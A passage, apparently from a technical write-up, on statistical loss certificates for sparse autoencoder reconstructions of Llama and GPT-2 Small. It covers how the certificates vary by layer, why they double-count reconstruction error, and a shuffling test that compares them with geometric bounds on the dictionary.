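| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 12.52 | 450,000 | 36% |
| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 10.72 | 150,000 | 47% |
| 28 | 7.84 | 2.56 | 10.55 | 90,000 | 50% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 7.17 | 10,000 | 67% |

(The layer comparison tested sample sizes in steps of 20,000, which is why layer 30 needs 10,000 sequences here and 5,008 above.)

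Reconstructions in the later layers were more accurate, and the remaining layers amplified their errors less. The pattern did not hold for GPT-2 Small's simple certificate, which hardly varied with depth. Some of Llama's poor results may also come from the test itself, because its SAE at layer 30 was built to use 192 atoms at a time and the experiments kept only 64. The number of sequences needed there fell to about 1,000 with 128 atoms and rose to about 774,000 with 16.

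The certificate counts the damage from reconstruction twice. Llama's own loss is 5.29 bits, and the proxy's loss is roughly that plus the reconstruction gap, which the certificate then adds again. At layer 16 this puts the limit on loss 0.08 bits above uniform guessing, although the proxy itself does much better than guessing. A bound on the gap alone would be easier to interpret. By the same method, the average gap at layer 30 is at most about 1.18 bits, with more than 98% confidence.

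Uniform guessing is also an easy standard to beat. The certificate at layer 20 counts as non-vacuous even though the SAE version agrees with the model's top prediction only about a third of the time there. Using an SAE to explain particular predictions would require much closer agreement.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal used a shuffling test to check whether it matters which atoms receive which strengths. They fixed one random permutation of the atoms and gave each atom's strength to its replacement, keeping the number of active atoms and their strengths the same. The reconstruction gap increased substantially in all three models, so sparsity alone cannot explain why the proxies work. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out that a dictionary of meaningless directions could fail the same way, so the test is not evidence that the atoms are interpretable.

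The shuffling test also shows how this certificate differs from a geometric one. Shuffling leaves the set of atoms unchanged, so their total overlap, coherence and Welch minimum stay the same while the predictions deteriorate. Adding dead atoms to an already wide dictionary raises its certified overlap without changing any predictions. A geometric minimum holds with certainty for a given dictionary on any text, but it puts no limit on the loss. The loss certificate limits the loss with 95% confidence, and only for text like the test sample. It became vacuous when Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal fed the models random tokens, and it would be identical for two dictionaries with the same reconstructions, even if their overlaps were very different.
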